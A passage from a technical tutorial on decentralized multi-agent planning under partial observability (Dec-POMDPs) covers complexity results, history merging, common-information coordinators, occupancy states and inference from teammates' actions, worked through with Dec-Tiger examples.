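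At four steps, the total is the same 6,651 evaluations plus seven times 43,046,721. The search extended only seven three-step candidates, but it evaluated every continuation of each, and two agents with eight possible histories each can choose their last actions in 3¹⁶ (43,046,721) ways. A better bound could at best reduce the seven to one. A worse bound, which assumes that the agents will see the state, led to 37.5 billion evaluations and a running time of five days instead of 53 minutes.

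### Why separated observations make planning so hard

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, that no method can be fast on every Dec-POMDP, even one that avoids listing all those continuations. They considered the yes-or-no question of whether some joint policy earns at least a given return, for horizons shorter than the number of states.

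The answer involves three classes of problems. P contains those that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP contains those for which a "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time, though finding the proof may take much longer. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

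Deciding whether a policy can achieve a given expected total reward within a finite horizon is P-complete for MDPs and PSPACE-complete for POMDPs. Bernstein and colleagues proved that it is NEXP-complete for Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents. Because P and NEXP are known to be different, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem for Dec-POMDPs. The same is strongly suspected for POMDPs but has not been proven. Exact methods for POMDPs take exponential time in the worst case, and those for Dec-POMDPs most likely need doubly exponential time.

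Showing that the problem belongs to NEXP is fairly easy. A joint policy is exponentially long, but given one, an algorithm can compute its return in exponential time by working through the possible sequences of observations. Showing that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NEXP is more difficult. The proof does this by converting a tiling problem into a Dec-POMDP.

The puzzle is to fill an n×n grid with square tiles of a few types. One list gives the pairs of types that may sit side by side, and another gives the pairs that may sit one above the other. A particular type must go in the top left corner. Because n is written in binary, the puzzle has a short description even when the grid is enormous. Thirty digits are enough for a billion squares on each side. Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution was already known to be NEXP-complete.

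The Dec-POMDP is a test that two agents take about the grid:

1. The environment picks two squares at random, one binary digit at a time. Agent 1 sees only the digits of one square and agent 2 only those of the other. They have nothing to decide during this phase.
2. Each agent names a tile type for its own square.
3. The team receives 0 if its answers pass every check that applies, and −1 otherwise. If the agents have the same square, they must name the same type. If agent 1 has the top left corner, it must name the required type. If agent 1's square is directly to the left of agent 2's or directly above it, the two types must be on the relevant list.

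If the puzzle has a solution, both agents can memorise it and will always receive 0. Conversely, if the team's average reward is 0, the agents must pass the checks for every pair of squares the environment could pick. They must agree whenever they have the same square, so both use the same assignment of types to squares. That assignment also passes the other checks, so it solves the puzzle. The team can therefore earn at least 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

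The Dec-POMDP also has to be small, or just writing it down would take exponential time. Its state therefore can't record which squares the environment picked. It records only the last digit, the number of digits so far, and what is needed to check whether the squares are equal or adjacent and whether agent 1 has the corner. This is enough because the environment gives the lowest digits first and alternates between the two squares. Adding 1 to a binary number turns the 1s at its low end into 0s, turns the next 0 into a 1, and leaves the other digits unchanged. To check whether one coordinate is 1 more than another, the environment only has to track which of these stages it has reached. Picking both squares in the billion-by-billion grid takes only 120 steps.

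A small tiling puzzle shows the effect of separating the agents. Each tile is black or white, and the corner tile must be black. Two tiles may sit side by side only if the left one is black and the right one is white, but any two may sit one above the other. A 4×4 grid has no solution, because the second tile in a row would have to be white to follow the first and black to precede the third.

Agents that pooled their observations would still score 0 every time. They would answer "black, white" if agent 1's square was directly to the left of agent 2's, and "black, black" otherwise. They could call the second square in a row white when the other square was the first, and black when it was the third. Separated agents can't adapt their answers like this, since neither knows which square the other has. Their best policy fails for one pair of squares in each row, or 4 of the 256 equally likely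 pairs, so its average reward is −1/64.

A planner for the pooled team can thus handle each pair of squares separately, but a planner for separated agents must choose one answer for each square that fits the answers for all its neighbours, which amounts to filling in the whole grid. Complexity theorists had already seen this effect in interactive proofs, where an examiner with little computing power questions provers with unlimited power. In 1991 Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that an examiner can check the answer to any problem in NEXP by questioning two provers that cannot confer.

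The problem is just as hard when the agents' combined observations reveal the full state, which makes it a Dec-MDP. Bernstein and colleagues show this by adding a third agent that sees the entire state but has only one action, so it cannot act on what it sees. Their first proof left the two-agent Dec-MDP open, but a longer version published in 2002 covered it. With free communication, planning for a Dec-MDP would be only P-complete.

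### Settling for less than the best

Finding a joint policy whose return is within a fixed error of the best is also NEXP-complete. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003) proved this in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, using interactive proofs with several provers. The tiling proof is not enough to establish this result, because it relies on very small differences in return. In the billion-by-billion grid, failing for a single pair of squares would lower the average reward by about 10⁻³⁶, which is too small to matter in practice.

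Oliehoek and colleagues point out that unless NEXP equals EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, a method that avoids doubly exponential time can't guarantee that its error will stay below a fixed limit on every problem. Such a method may still do well on the problems people care about. They compared the returns of a leading approximate method with the optimal returns. The method earned 9.91 in six-step Dec-Tiger, where the optimum was 10.38, and 53.04 in three-step box pushing, where the optimum was 66.08. The second shortfall is much larger, but it could not have been detected without the optimal value.

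For longer horizons, computing optimal values is usually infeasible, so researchers compute an upper bound instead. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in "Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*", do this by assuming that the agents see the state at regular intervals, which limits the number of beliefs the planner has to consider. To find policies, they give up the guarantee of optimality and let the agents remember only a window of recent observations. A policy whose return is close to the upper bound is also close to optimal. A wide gap is harder to interpret, because the policy could be poor or the bound could be loose.

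When tasks have no fixed end, no algorithm can find an exactly optimal policy for every problem, even with one agent, and the best policy may need unlimited memory. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014) instead gives each agent a finite-state controller, which is a fixed set of memory nodes. Each node specifies an action, or probabilities for several actions, and which node comes next after each observation. With a discount factor below 1, rewards in the distant future hardly count, so a large enough controller can come as close to the optimum as desired. The paper's method finds such a controller in finite time, but in practice it usually runs out of time or memory first.

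### Problems where history matters less

NEXP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many problems have structure that makes them easier. One example is independence, which *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) illustrates with two robots trying to meet on a grid. Each knows its own position but can't see the other. Moves sometimes fail, and the chance that one robot's move fails doesn't depend on what the other robot does.

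In such a problem, the state splits into one part for each agent. An agent's actions affect only its own part, and its observations give information only about that part. The reward can still depend on both parts, as it does when the robots are trying to meet. If the problem is also a Dec-MDP, each agent knows its own part exactly. Its earlier observations are then of no further use, because they carry no information about its teammate and its own next position depends only on where it is now.

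An agent can therefore choose its action from its current position and the time. On an 8×8 grid with ten steps, a policy needs 64 × 10 = 640 entries. In a general problem with 64 observations, it would need 64⁹ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶ entries for the tenth step alone, one for each observation sequence. Goldman and Zilberstein show that this class of problems is NP-complete. A planner can check a proposed joint policy in polynomial time, but there are still exponentially many to choose from.

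Their proof depends on both independence and the Dec-MDP property. If the robots were unsure of their own positions, earlier observations could help them work out where they were. Goldman and Zilberstein conjecture that the agents would then need their whole histories, and leave open whether such problems are easier than NEXP.

Some goals make the problem easier still. If the robots can meet at only one place and every move costs the same, each should take the route with the lowest expected cost to that place, and the problem becomes P-complete. With several meeting places, a delayed robot may prefer to switch to another one, but its teammate won't know. The problem stays P-complete only if neither robot can ever gain by switching. Without independence, having a goal doesn't make the problem easier, because the tiling test can also be written as a problem with a goal.

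*Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec, 2012) proves that agents in independent Dec-MDPs can ignore their histories whatever policies their teammates follow. The earlier proof had assumed that the teammates ignored their histories too. The paper uses this result to find optimal policies for teams of up to ten agents.

Sparse interaction makes large numbers of joint actions easier to handle. In a sensor network, for example, the reward for tracking a target may depend only on the few sensors near it. If ten agents with five actions each stand in a row and each interacts only with its neighbours, the team's reward is a sum of nine terms, each with 25 combinations of actions. Specifying the reward then takes 225 numbers for each state, instead of 9.8 million to cover every joint action. Dibangoye and colleagues point out that planning methods for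 such networks do well when each agent's rewards depend on few others. If every agent's reward depends on all the others, there is no reason to expect these methods to beat general ones.

### Merging histories that make no difference

Dec-Tiger is not independent, because opening a door resets the tiger for both agents. But some of its histories are still interchangeable, such as hearing left then right and hearing right then left. Oliehoek and colleagues merge such histories automatically and prove that this doesn't change the best return.

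A single agent can merge two histories if they lead to the same belief about the tiger. In a team, two such histories might still lead the agent to expect different actions from its teammate. The method therefore merges two histories only if they give the same probability to every combination of a state and the teammates' histories. Histories that meet this condition will still meet it after the agent takes the same action and receives the same observation in both cases, so the agent never needs to tell them apart again.

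While both agents keep listening in Dec-Tiger, only the number of sounds from each side matters. After three sounds, each agent has four cases to plan for instead of eight histories. This cuts the number of ways the pair can choose their fourth actions from 3¹⁶, about 43 million, to 3⁸ = 6,561.

Oliehoek and colleagues also stop the search from listing every continuation of a partial policy. A second search inside the first produces the continuations one at a time, starting with the best, and most are never needed. With a limit of one hour and 2 GB of memory, the three versions took the following times on Dec-Tiger, not counting the time to compute the bounds:

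| Steps | Best return | Plain search | With merging | With merging and one continuation at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.80 | 563 s | 0.27 s | 0.01 s or less |
| 5 | 7.03 | out of memory | 21 s | 0.02 s |
| 6 | 10.38 | – | out of memory | 46 s |
| 7 | – | – | – | out of time |

These are large improvements, but they extend the solvable horizon by only two steps. The time rises from 0.02 seconds at five steps to 46 seconds at six.

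Merging histories helps far more in other problems. In one, two senders share a channel and lose their messages if both transmit at once. Each sender's observations reveal only what the two of them just did, which it could already work out from their policies. The method can therefore merge all of an agent's histories into one, and it finds optimal policies for 900 steps.

In Firefighting problems of up to five steps, no histories can be merged. In the six-step problem, the optimal policy starts by sending both agents to the middle house, where together they are certain to put out the fire. Whether they then see flames there gives them no new information, so their histories can be merged. The version that only merges histories therefore solves the six-step problem in 0.08 seconds but runs out of memory on the five-step one.

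Adding agents still makes the problem much harder. In a firefighting variant where each agent can reach only two houses, the improved search could handle four steps with four agents but only two steps with six agents.

### What neural networks change

Most current MARL methods use function approximation instead of searching through policies one by one. The approximator is usually a neural network, which has far fewer adjustable numbers, or weights, than the table it replaces has entries. This addresses each kind of growth in a different way.

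A network can take a description of the state as input instead of looking the state up in a table. The positions of ten robots are 20 coordinates, even though there are 10²⁶ possible placements. Training on one placement also changes the network's output for similar ones, so it can respond to placements that did not appear in training. This generalisation can cause mistakes when similar placements require different actions.

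To avoid needing an output for every joint action, each agent can have its own network, or its own copy of a shared one, with one output per action. Ten robots with five actions each then need 50 outputs instead of 9.8 million. Training still has to account for how the agents' actions work together. A common way to do this is value factorisation, which builds the team's value out of one value per agent.

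Recurrent networks are the usual way to compress histories. Such a network stores a fixed-length list of numbers and updates it after each observation, which is a learned counterpart to merging histories. In Dec-Tiger, it could do well by learning to count the sounds from each side. But it isn't guaranteed to discard only irrelevant information, whereas the exact method merges histories only after checking that the differences between them are irrelevant.

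The network also can't represent every policy. With a million 32-bit weights, it can represent at most 2^(32 million) different policies. An agent with four actions and five observations already has about 2^(122 million) policies at 12 steps, so the network can't represent most of them. Good policies are often much simpler than a typical one. For example, "open the door after three matching sounds" takes one line to write down. But the network may still be unable to represent the best policy, and even if it can, training may not find it.

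Training usually adjusts a network's weights in small steps that raise the return, and it can stop at a joint policy that no small change improves. The hardness of approximation also applies to networks. They make it possible to train teams on problems far too large for exact search, but without an optimal value or a tight upper bound, a high return doesn't show how much better the team could have done.

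## Beliefs that a whole team can plan with

Suppose an agent in Dec-Tiger has listened twice and heard the tiger on the left both times. It is 97% sure that the tiger is on the left, and this belief is correct given what it has heard. Its best action still depends on its teammate, which has also listened twice. The table gives the average team reward for the next step:

| This agent's action | Teammate opens a door only if its two sounds agree | Teammate opens the left door whatever it has heard |
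|---|---|---|
| Open the right door | 11.1 | −100 |
| Listen | 3.7 | −97.7 |
| Open the left door | −95.7 | −47.9 |

If the teammate waits for two agreeing sounds, the agent should open the right-hand door. If the teammate is going to open the left-hand door regardless, the agent's least bad choice is to open it too, even though the tiger is almost certainly behind it. A rule based only on the belief about the tiger will choose the wrong door in one of these cases.

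An agent that knew its teammate's policy could compute its own best response, but a planner has to choose both policies, so neither is known in advance. The planner could alternate between them, fixing one while improving the other, but Mahajan and Mannan (2013) warn in *Decentralized stochastic control* that the result can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint policy.

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) point out in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* that agents with different information hold different beliefs, so a joint plan can't be based on any single agent's belief. They instead plan with a belief that every agent can compute and that is the same for all of them.

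### A coordinator who knows only what everyone knows

Common information is what every agent knows and knows that the others know. In the model of Nayyar and colleagues, a protocol fixed in advance determines which observations and actions each agent passes to a shared memory. An agent's private information is whatever it remembers but has not shared.

The split reduces the number of options a planner has to compare, even for a single decision. In a simple example, two agents see the same binary signal, each also sees a private binary signal, and each then picks one of two actions. An agent's policy has to cover four combinations of signals, so there are 2⁴ = 16 policies per agent and 256 joint policies. But both agents know the common signal when they act, so a planner can solve a separate problem for each of its two values. In each problem, an agent only needs a response to its private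 signal, which gives it four possible responses. The planner therefore compares 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of responses per problem, or 32 in total.

For tasks with many steps, Nayyar and colleagues extend the idea as follows:

1. Imagine a coordinator who sees the common information and nothing else.
2. At each step, the coordinator gives every agent a prescription, which is a function from the agent's private information to an action. One prescription in Dec-Tiger is "open the right-hand door if your last sound came from the left, and otherwise listen".
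3. Each agent applies its prescription to its private information and acts. The coordinator doesn't find out what that information was unless the agents share it.
4. The coordinator is now a single decision-maker facing a POMDP. The hidden part is the state together with everybody's private information, the coordinator's "actions" are prescriptions, and its "observations" are whatever the agents newly share.
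5. Any plan for the coordinator is also a joint policy for the real agents, with the same expected return, and the reverse holds too. An optimal plan for the coordinator therefore solves the original problem.

The coordinator does not have to exist. Mahajan and Mannan note that its calculations use only information that all the agents have, so each agent can do them itself and get the same prescriptions.

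Since the coordinator faces a POMDP, it can summarise its history in a belief. Write p = ⟨p₁, …, pₙ⟩ for the agents' private information and π(s, p) for the probability the coordinator gives to state s and private information p. If gᵢ is the prescription for agent i, the joint action is g(p) = ⟨g₁(p₁), …, gₙ(pₙ)⟩. The best expected return from step t onward is then

V_t(π) = max over g of [ Σ π(s, p) R(s, g(p)) + Σ Pr(z | π, g) V_{t+1}(π′) ]

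The first sum runs over states and private information and gives the expected reward for this step. The second runs over z, the information the agents might share next, and π′ is the belief that would result. A planner starts with the last step, where only the first sum applies, and works backward.

An agent following the solution needs its private information and π, and can discard the rest of the common history. This is safe only because all the agents do it. If a teammate's policy depended on a detail of the common history that π leaves out, an agent might need that detail to predict the teammate's actions. Nayyar and colleagues therefore could not have reached the result by studying one agent at a time with the others' policies held fixed.

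The method also requires that the shared memory never lose anything, because otherwise the coordinator could not update its belief. What an agent keeps in private memory must not depend on the contents of the shared memory. If it did, the coordinator's hidden state would have to include the whole common history and would grow at every step.

### One update by hand

In standard Dec-Tiger, the agents do not share what they hear or do. In a variant where each agent learns, one step late, what its teammate heard and did, only the latest sound each agent heard is private, and all earlier sounds are common information.

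Both agents listen at the first step. Neither has shared anything yet, so the coordinator must allow for two positions of the tiger and four pairs of sounds, which makes eight combinations. For example, if the tiger is on the left, both agents hear it there with probability 0.7225, so this combination has probability 0.5 × 0.7225 ≈ 36.1%. The middle columns of the table show the other probabilities before the update.

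Say the coordinator now prescribes "listen, whatever you heard". The agents listen again, each hears a second sound, and the first two sounds become common. Both turn out to have come from the left. The coordinator updates its belief in two stages:

- It keeps only the possibilities in which both first sounds came from the left. These had probabilities of 36.1% and 1.1%, which scale up to 97.0% for "tiger on the left" and 3.0% for "tiger on the right".
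- It then adds the second sounds, which are still private. If the tiger is on the left, both agents hear it there again with probability 0.7225, so that combination now has probability 0.970 × 0.7225 ≈ 70.1%.

| Latest sounds (agent 1, agent 2) | Before: tiger left | Before: tiger right | After: tiger left | After: tiger right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 36.1% | 1.1% | 70.1% | 0.1% |
| left, right | 6.4% | 6.4% | 12.4% | 0.4% |
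| right, left | 6.4% | 6.4% | 12.4% | 0.4% |
| right, right | 1.1% | 36.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

With one step left, the coordinator looks for the best pair of prescriptions. Telling each agent to open the right-hand door if its last sound came from the left, and otherwise to listen, earns 15.3 on average. Telling both to open the right-hand door whatever they just heard earns 17.9, the most of any pair. An agent whose second sound came from the right therefore still opens the right-hand door. That sound made it less sure where the tiger is, but it knows its teammate will open the same door.

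If the first two sounds had disagreed, the best prescription would have been for both agents to listen. So in both cases, each agent ignores what only it has heard. The first sounds agree with probability 0.745, so the best three-step return is −4 + 0.745 × 17.9 + 0.255 × (−2) ≈ 8.8.

The same method gives the return when agent 2 immediately learns what agent 1 heard, but agent 1 learns what agent 2 heard one step late. Three of the four sounds are then common knowledge by the third step. Both agents should assume the tiger is on the side that most of these three sounds came from, and open the other door.

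| When sounds reach the teammate | Best three-step return |
|---|---|
| Never | 5.19 |
| One step late | 8.82 |
| Agent 1's at once, agent 2's one step late | 11.75 |
| At once | 13.02 |

Even late sharing recovers nearly half of the 7.8 that the team loses when its information is divided.

It also makes planning easier. Before the third step, an agent could face eight cases, given four possible pairs of first sounds and two possibilities for its own latest sound. A search that treated these cases together would have to compare 3⁸ × 3⁸ ≈ 43 million pairs of responses. The coordinator compares 81 pairs of responses for each of the four pairs of first sounds, or 324 in all.

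### When nothing is common: the occupancy state

If the agents share nothing, the coordinator never observes anything. Its belief still changes from step to step, but only because of the prescriptions it has given. Nayyar and colleagues note that the belief is then an unconditional distribution, which a planner can calculate before the game starts.

Dec-POMDP researchers call this kind of distribution an occupancy state. It gives the probability of each combination of state and joint history under the policies the agents have followed so far. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Zhang, Miehling and Başar, 2019) describes the coordinator's belief as a generalisation of the occupancy state.

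Let η(s, θ) be the probability that the state is s and the joint history is θ. Suppose the planner's rule for the next step is g, so that the agents take joint action a = g(θ) after history θ. Each entry then splits into new ones, one for every possible next state s′ and joint observation o:

η′(s′, ⟨θ, a, o⟩) = O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) η(s, θ)

The right-hand side is the same as in the ordinary belief update. But the planner has not observed anything, so it keeps a branch for every possible observation instead of keeping one and rescaling.

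Dibangoye and colleagues explain in their work on independent Dec-MDPs that a belief is conditional on one particular joint history, while an occupancy state averages over all the histories that might have happened. Agents in these independent problems can ignore their histories, so a distribution over states is enough. In a general Dec-POMDP, the distribution must also cover the joint histories. After two rounds of listening in Dec-Tiger, for example, the occupancy state has 32 entries, one for each combination of the tiger's two possible positions and the sixteen possible pairs of sound sequences.

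The planner can evaluate any rule for the next step by averaging the reward over these entries. For "open a door if your two sounds agree", the average is 9.19, as calculated earlier.

The choice of rule also changes what later observations mean. Suppose that under the rule for the second step, agent 1 opens the right-hand door if its first sound came from the left, and agent 2 listens. Agent 2 hears the tiger on the left at both steps. There is a 74.5% chance that agent 1's first sound also came from the left, in which case agent 1 opened the door, the tiger moved at random and agent 2's belief in "left" should be 0.5. Otherwise, the two agents' first sounds cancel out, and agent 2's second sound raises the belief to 0.85. Agent 2's overall belief in "left" is therefore 0.745 × 0.5 + 0.255 × 0.85 ≈ 0.59. If both agents had listened under the rule, the same two sounds would have given agent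 2 a belief of 0.97. Agent 2 acts the same way and hears the same sounds in both cases, so it needs to know its teammate's rule to interpret them.

*Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* (Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, 2016) uses the occupancy state to turn any Dec-POMDP into an MDP. The MDP's states are occupancy states, and its actions are rules for all the agents. It is deterministic because the current occupancy state and the chosen rule determine the next occupancy state. It is also fully observed because the planner can always calculate the occupancy state exactly, even though nobody sees where the tiger is. As with single-agent beliefs, there are infinitely many of these states.

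The best expected return is a piecewise linear, convex function of the occupancy state. For any fixed plan for the rest of the game, the expected return is a weighted average of the returns from each entry, so it is linear in those weights. The best return is the maximum of these linear functions. For example, suppose the agents in Dec-Tiger have one step left and have heard no sounds, and let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. They expect to earn 70b − 50 if both open the right-hand door, 20 − 70b if both open the left-hand door, and −2 if both listen. A graph of the best return against b is a V shape with its bottom cut off, and the agents should listen if b is between about 0.31 and 0.69.

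This shape lets a planner reuse earlier results. A plan found for one occupancy state gives a lower bound on the best return at every other one, and by convexity, the best returns at two occupancy states give an upper bound at any mixture of them. Single-agent POMDP planners already use the same properties. *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (Cunha, Castellini and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler proof of convexity for teams and also establishes it for some games in which the players have different rewards.

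The occupancy state gets simpler as agents share more information. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) lists several such cases. For example, the occupancy state reduces to an ordinary belief if all actions and observations are public, and to the state itself if every agent can see the state.

### The price of choosing functions

Both constructions turn a problem with several decision-makers into one with a single decision-maker. But at every step, that decision-maker has to choose a function for each agent, whereas an ordinary POMDP planner chooses an action.

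Mahajan and Mannan argue that if a single calculation is to give every agent its optimal policy, it has to return instructions for using private information rather than actions. The calculation must run on information that all the agents have. If it returned actions, they couldn't depend on any agent's private information, and the team would waste that information.

An agent with |Aᵢ| actions and |Mᵢ| possible contents of its private memory has |Aᵢ|^|Mᵢ| prescriptions to choose from, and the number for the team is the product over agents. In Dec-Tiger, the number depends on how late the sounds reach the teammate:

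| Delay in steps | Private sound sequences per agent | Pairs of prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 81 |
| 2 | 4 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 8 | 43 million |
| Never shared | doubles at every step | squares at every step |

When agents share their information without delay, prescriptions are just joint actions and the team faces an ordinary POMDP. The doubly exponential growth of the original problem returns if they share nothing.

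Choosing prescriptions takes little computation if agents have little private information. In an example from Mahajan and Mannan, two devices send packets over one channel, and a transmission succeeds only if the other device stays silent and the channel is idle. Each device can store one packet. Both see who transmitted at the previous step, so the only private information that matters is whether a device has a packet now. A device without one can't transmit, so each device has only two possible prescriptions, "transmit if you have a packet" and "stay silent".

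The belief in this example consists of three probabilities: one for each of the two devices having a packet, and one for the channel being busy. When the penalty for a transmission is 0.3 and the reward for a success is 1, the optimal plan normally has only the device more likely to have a packet transmit, and keeps both silent for one step after they find the channel busy. When the penalty is 0.1, the plan sometimes lets both devices transmit if one of them is unlikely to have a packet. As in Dec-Tiger, the optimal plan carries some risk, here of an occasional collision.

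In larger problems, a planner can try to avoid comparing all the prescriptions. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) has the planner choose one agent's rule at a time, taking the earlier choices into account. The agents still act simultaneously, and the paper proves that the planner can find an optimal joint policy this way. At the third step of standard Dec-Tiger, this replaces one choice among 6,561 pairs of rules with two successive choices, each among 81 rules. An exhaustive search would still cover all 6,561 pairs, so the gain depends on ruling out most of the first agent's rules early.

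Zhang and colleagues have agents plan during the task by simulating possible futures from the current belief only, which avoids solving the dynamic program for every possible belief. The simulations use random numbers, so agents planning separately could arrive at different prescriptions. To prevent this, all the agents use the same random number generator. Each then builds an identical search tree and reads off its own part of the plan without sending a message.

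### Dropping old common information

Sharing reduces an agent's private information but adds to the common information. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, show that sharing alone doesn't make long tasks manageable. Their basic planning method takes time proportional to the number of common histories multiplied by a polynomial in the number of private histories. If the agents never forget anything, the product of these two numbers at step t is at least (|A| |Ω|)^(t−1), where |A| and |Ω| are the numbers of joint actions and joint observations. For Dec-Tiger, this lower bound is 36^(t−1), or 46,656 by the fourth step, however the agents divide the information between common and private.

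Liu and Zhang therefore discard old common information. The coordinator assumes a uniform distribution over states L steps ago and applies Bayes' rule only to the last L steps. This truncated-history belief is a good approximation if recent observations are informative enough to make the starting distribution unimportant.

They express that condition as an observability assumption. For any two beliefs b and b′ over the state, the predicted distributions of the joint observation must satisfy

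‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

for some fixed γ > 0. Here O is the table of observation probabilities, with one row per state, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. In other words, beliefs that differ a lot must predict noticeably different observations. When both agents listen in Dec-Tiger, being sure of "left" and being sure of "right" are 2 apart as beliefs. The predicted probabilities of the four pairs of sounds are 1.4 apart, so γ = 0.7. If agents only ever heard noise, as they do just after a door opens, γ would be 0 and the assumption would fail.

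Suppose two observers start with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.1 that the tiger is on the left. After four sounds from the left, their beliefs are 0.999 and 0.991, so their starting beliefs hardly matter. But if the four sounds alternate between left and right, they cancel and the beliefs stay at 0.5 and 0.1. The guarantee for truncated beliefs therefore bounds the average error over the histories that the agents encounter, and allows large errors on rare ones. An L of order γ⁻⁴ log(|S|/ε) is enough to bring the average error below ε.

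Because the window is this short, the number of truncated histories is far smaller than the number of full ones. For several ways of sharing information, Liu and Zhang prove that a learning algorithm needs an amount of time and data of roughly

(|A| |Ω|)^(C γ⁻⁴ log(|S| h |Ω| / (γε)))

where h is the horizon and C is a constant they don't specify. Such a bound is called quasi-polynomial. If only the horizon grows, the bound is a polynomial in it, though possibly one of very high degree. If the numbers of joint actions and observations grow as well, the bound grows faster than any polynomial but still much more slowly than an exponential. It can be enormous even for small problems. Halving γ multiplies γ⁻⁴ by 16, and |A| and |Ω| themselves grow exponentially with the number of agents.

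A learner also can't try every prescription, because there are exponentially many. Liu and Zhang's algorithm separately estimates how likely each piece of private information is, given the recent common information, and what the agents observe next, given their private information and actions. The prescription doesn't affect either estimate, so the learner can combine them to predict the result of a prescription it has never used.

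For teams, there is an important catch. The general result promises only an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone. That can be far from the best joint policy, as when two agents are both set to open the tiger's door. Finding the best pair of prescriptions at even one step is NP-hard with two agents. Liu and Zhang identify three kinds of structure that remove this obstacle:

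- Only one agent at a time affects the state, and the team's reward is a sum of separate rewards for each agent's action.
- The agents form a hierarchy in which each one knows all the private information of those below it.
- The state, observations and rewards split into independent parts, one for each agent.

Dec-Tiger with the uneven delays described above fits the hierarchy, because agent 1 has no private information. With equal one-step delays it fits none of the three, because each agent privately hears a sound and the reward for opening a door depends on both actions. Comparing 81 pairs is easy, but the theory gives no efficient method for larger games of the same type.

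Liu and Zhang trained MAPPO and IPPO, a related algorithm that trains agents separately, on three simple cooperative tasks with different delays in sharing information. Shorter delays led to faster learning and better final results, except for MAPPO on one task. Their own method scored 13.06 in three-step Dec-Tiger, while two earlier methods based on common information scored −6, the return of a team that only listens. The 13.06 essentially equals the pooled-observation value of 13.02, which agents can't approach unless they share nearly everything, so it isn't comparable with the 5.19 that agents can earn without communication.

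To plan efficiently, agents need both shared information and informative observations. Liu and Zhang prove that if either is missing, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard. A team that shares everything but observes little still faces a hard POMDP. Planning also remains hard when the joint observations are informative but each agent receives only its own part.

Delays must also be at most logarithmic in the horizon, and the results cover delays of more than one step only if a single agent controls the state or no agent does. They therefore exclude standard Dec-Tiger, where the agents never share their sounds. They also exclude a version with a two-step delay, because either agent can reset the tiger by opening a door. The coordinator's belief would then depend on the rules the agents had been following, as agent 2's belief did when it fell from 0.97 to 0.59, and the proofs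 require a belief that doesn't depend on those rules.

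## What teammates' actions reveal

In many tasks, though not in standard Dec-Tiger, agents can see what their teammates do, and an action can reveal what the acting agent knows. If a robot turns back halfway down a corridor, a teammate behind it can guess that the way is blocked without seeing the obstacle or receiving a message.

Bayes' rule turns the guess into a probability. Let x be the acting agent's private information, let a be the action that the teammate sees, and let π(a | x) be the probability that the acting agent's policy chooses a when its information is x. Then

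P(x | a) ∝ π(a | x) P(x)

An action is informative if the agent's policy makes it more likely for some values of x than for others. If the agent would do the same thing whatever it knew, the action reveals nothing. The observer must assume a policy to use the formula, and the wrong policy can lead it to a false conclusion even if it observed the action accurately.

### One step towards a door

Suppose both agents in Dec-Tiger listen once, and agent 2 hears the tiger on the left. Agent 2's belief in "left" is then 0.85, and it assigns a probability of 0.745 to agent 1 having heard the same. Agent 2 then sees agent 1 step up to the right-hand door, a move that carries no penalty.

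If agent 1's policy is to step away from the sound, it must have heard the tiger on the left too. Agent 2's belief that the tiger is on the left then rises to 0.97, just as if agent 1 had reported the sound in a message. If agent 1's policy is instead to step towards the sound, perhaps to hear better next time, the same step means that it heard the tiger on the right. The two observations then cancel, and the correct belief is 0.5.

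| Agent 1's actual policy | Chance that it heard "left" | Correct belief in "left" | Average reward if both open the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always steps away from the sound | 100% | 0.97 | 17.9 |
| Steps away from the sound four times in five | 92% | 0.93 | 15.3 |
| Ignores the sound | 74.5% | 0.85 | 9.5 |
| Always steps towards the sound | 0% | 0.50 | −15 |

If agent 2 assumes that agent 1 is following the first policy when it is following the last, agent 2 will be 97% sure of something that has only a 50% chance of being true. If the team acted on that belief, it would expect a reward of 17.9 but get −15 on average, while it would have got −2 if both agents had listened.

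An observer that doesn't know the policy often assumes that the other agent is roughly rational. Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, use a standard version of this assumption to infer an agent's goal θ:

π(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a, θ))

Here Q(s, a, θ) is the best expected return after taking action a in state s if the goal is θ, and β controls how reliably the agent picks better actions. In their maze example, an agent with five possible destinations starts by moving northeast. That is the best move for three of the destinations, so the observer lowers its belief in the other two and still considers those three equally likely.

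The maze example uses β = 0.3, which makes a move that wastes one unit of reward about three-quarters as likely as the best move. With β = 3, it would be 5% as likely. An observer that assumes a high β therefore rules out goals quickly, but it will be confidently wrong if the agent took a detour around an obstacle the observer couldn't see.

### Beliefs about beliefs

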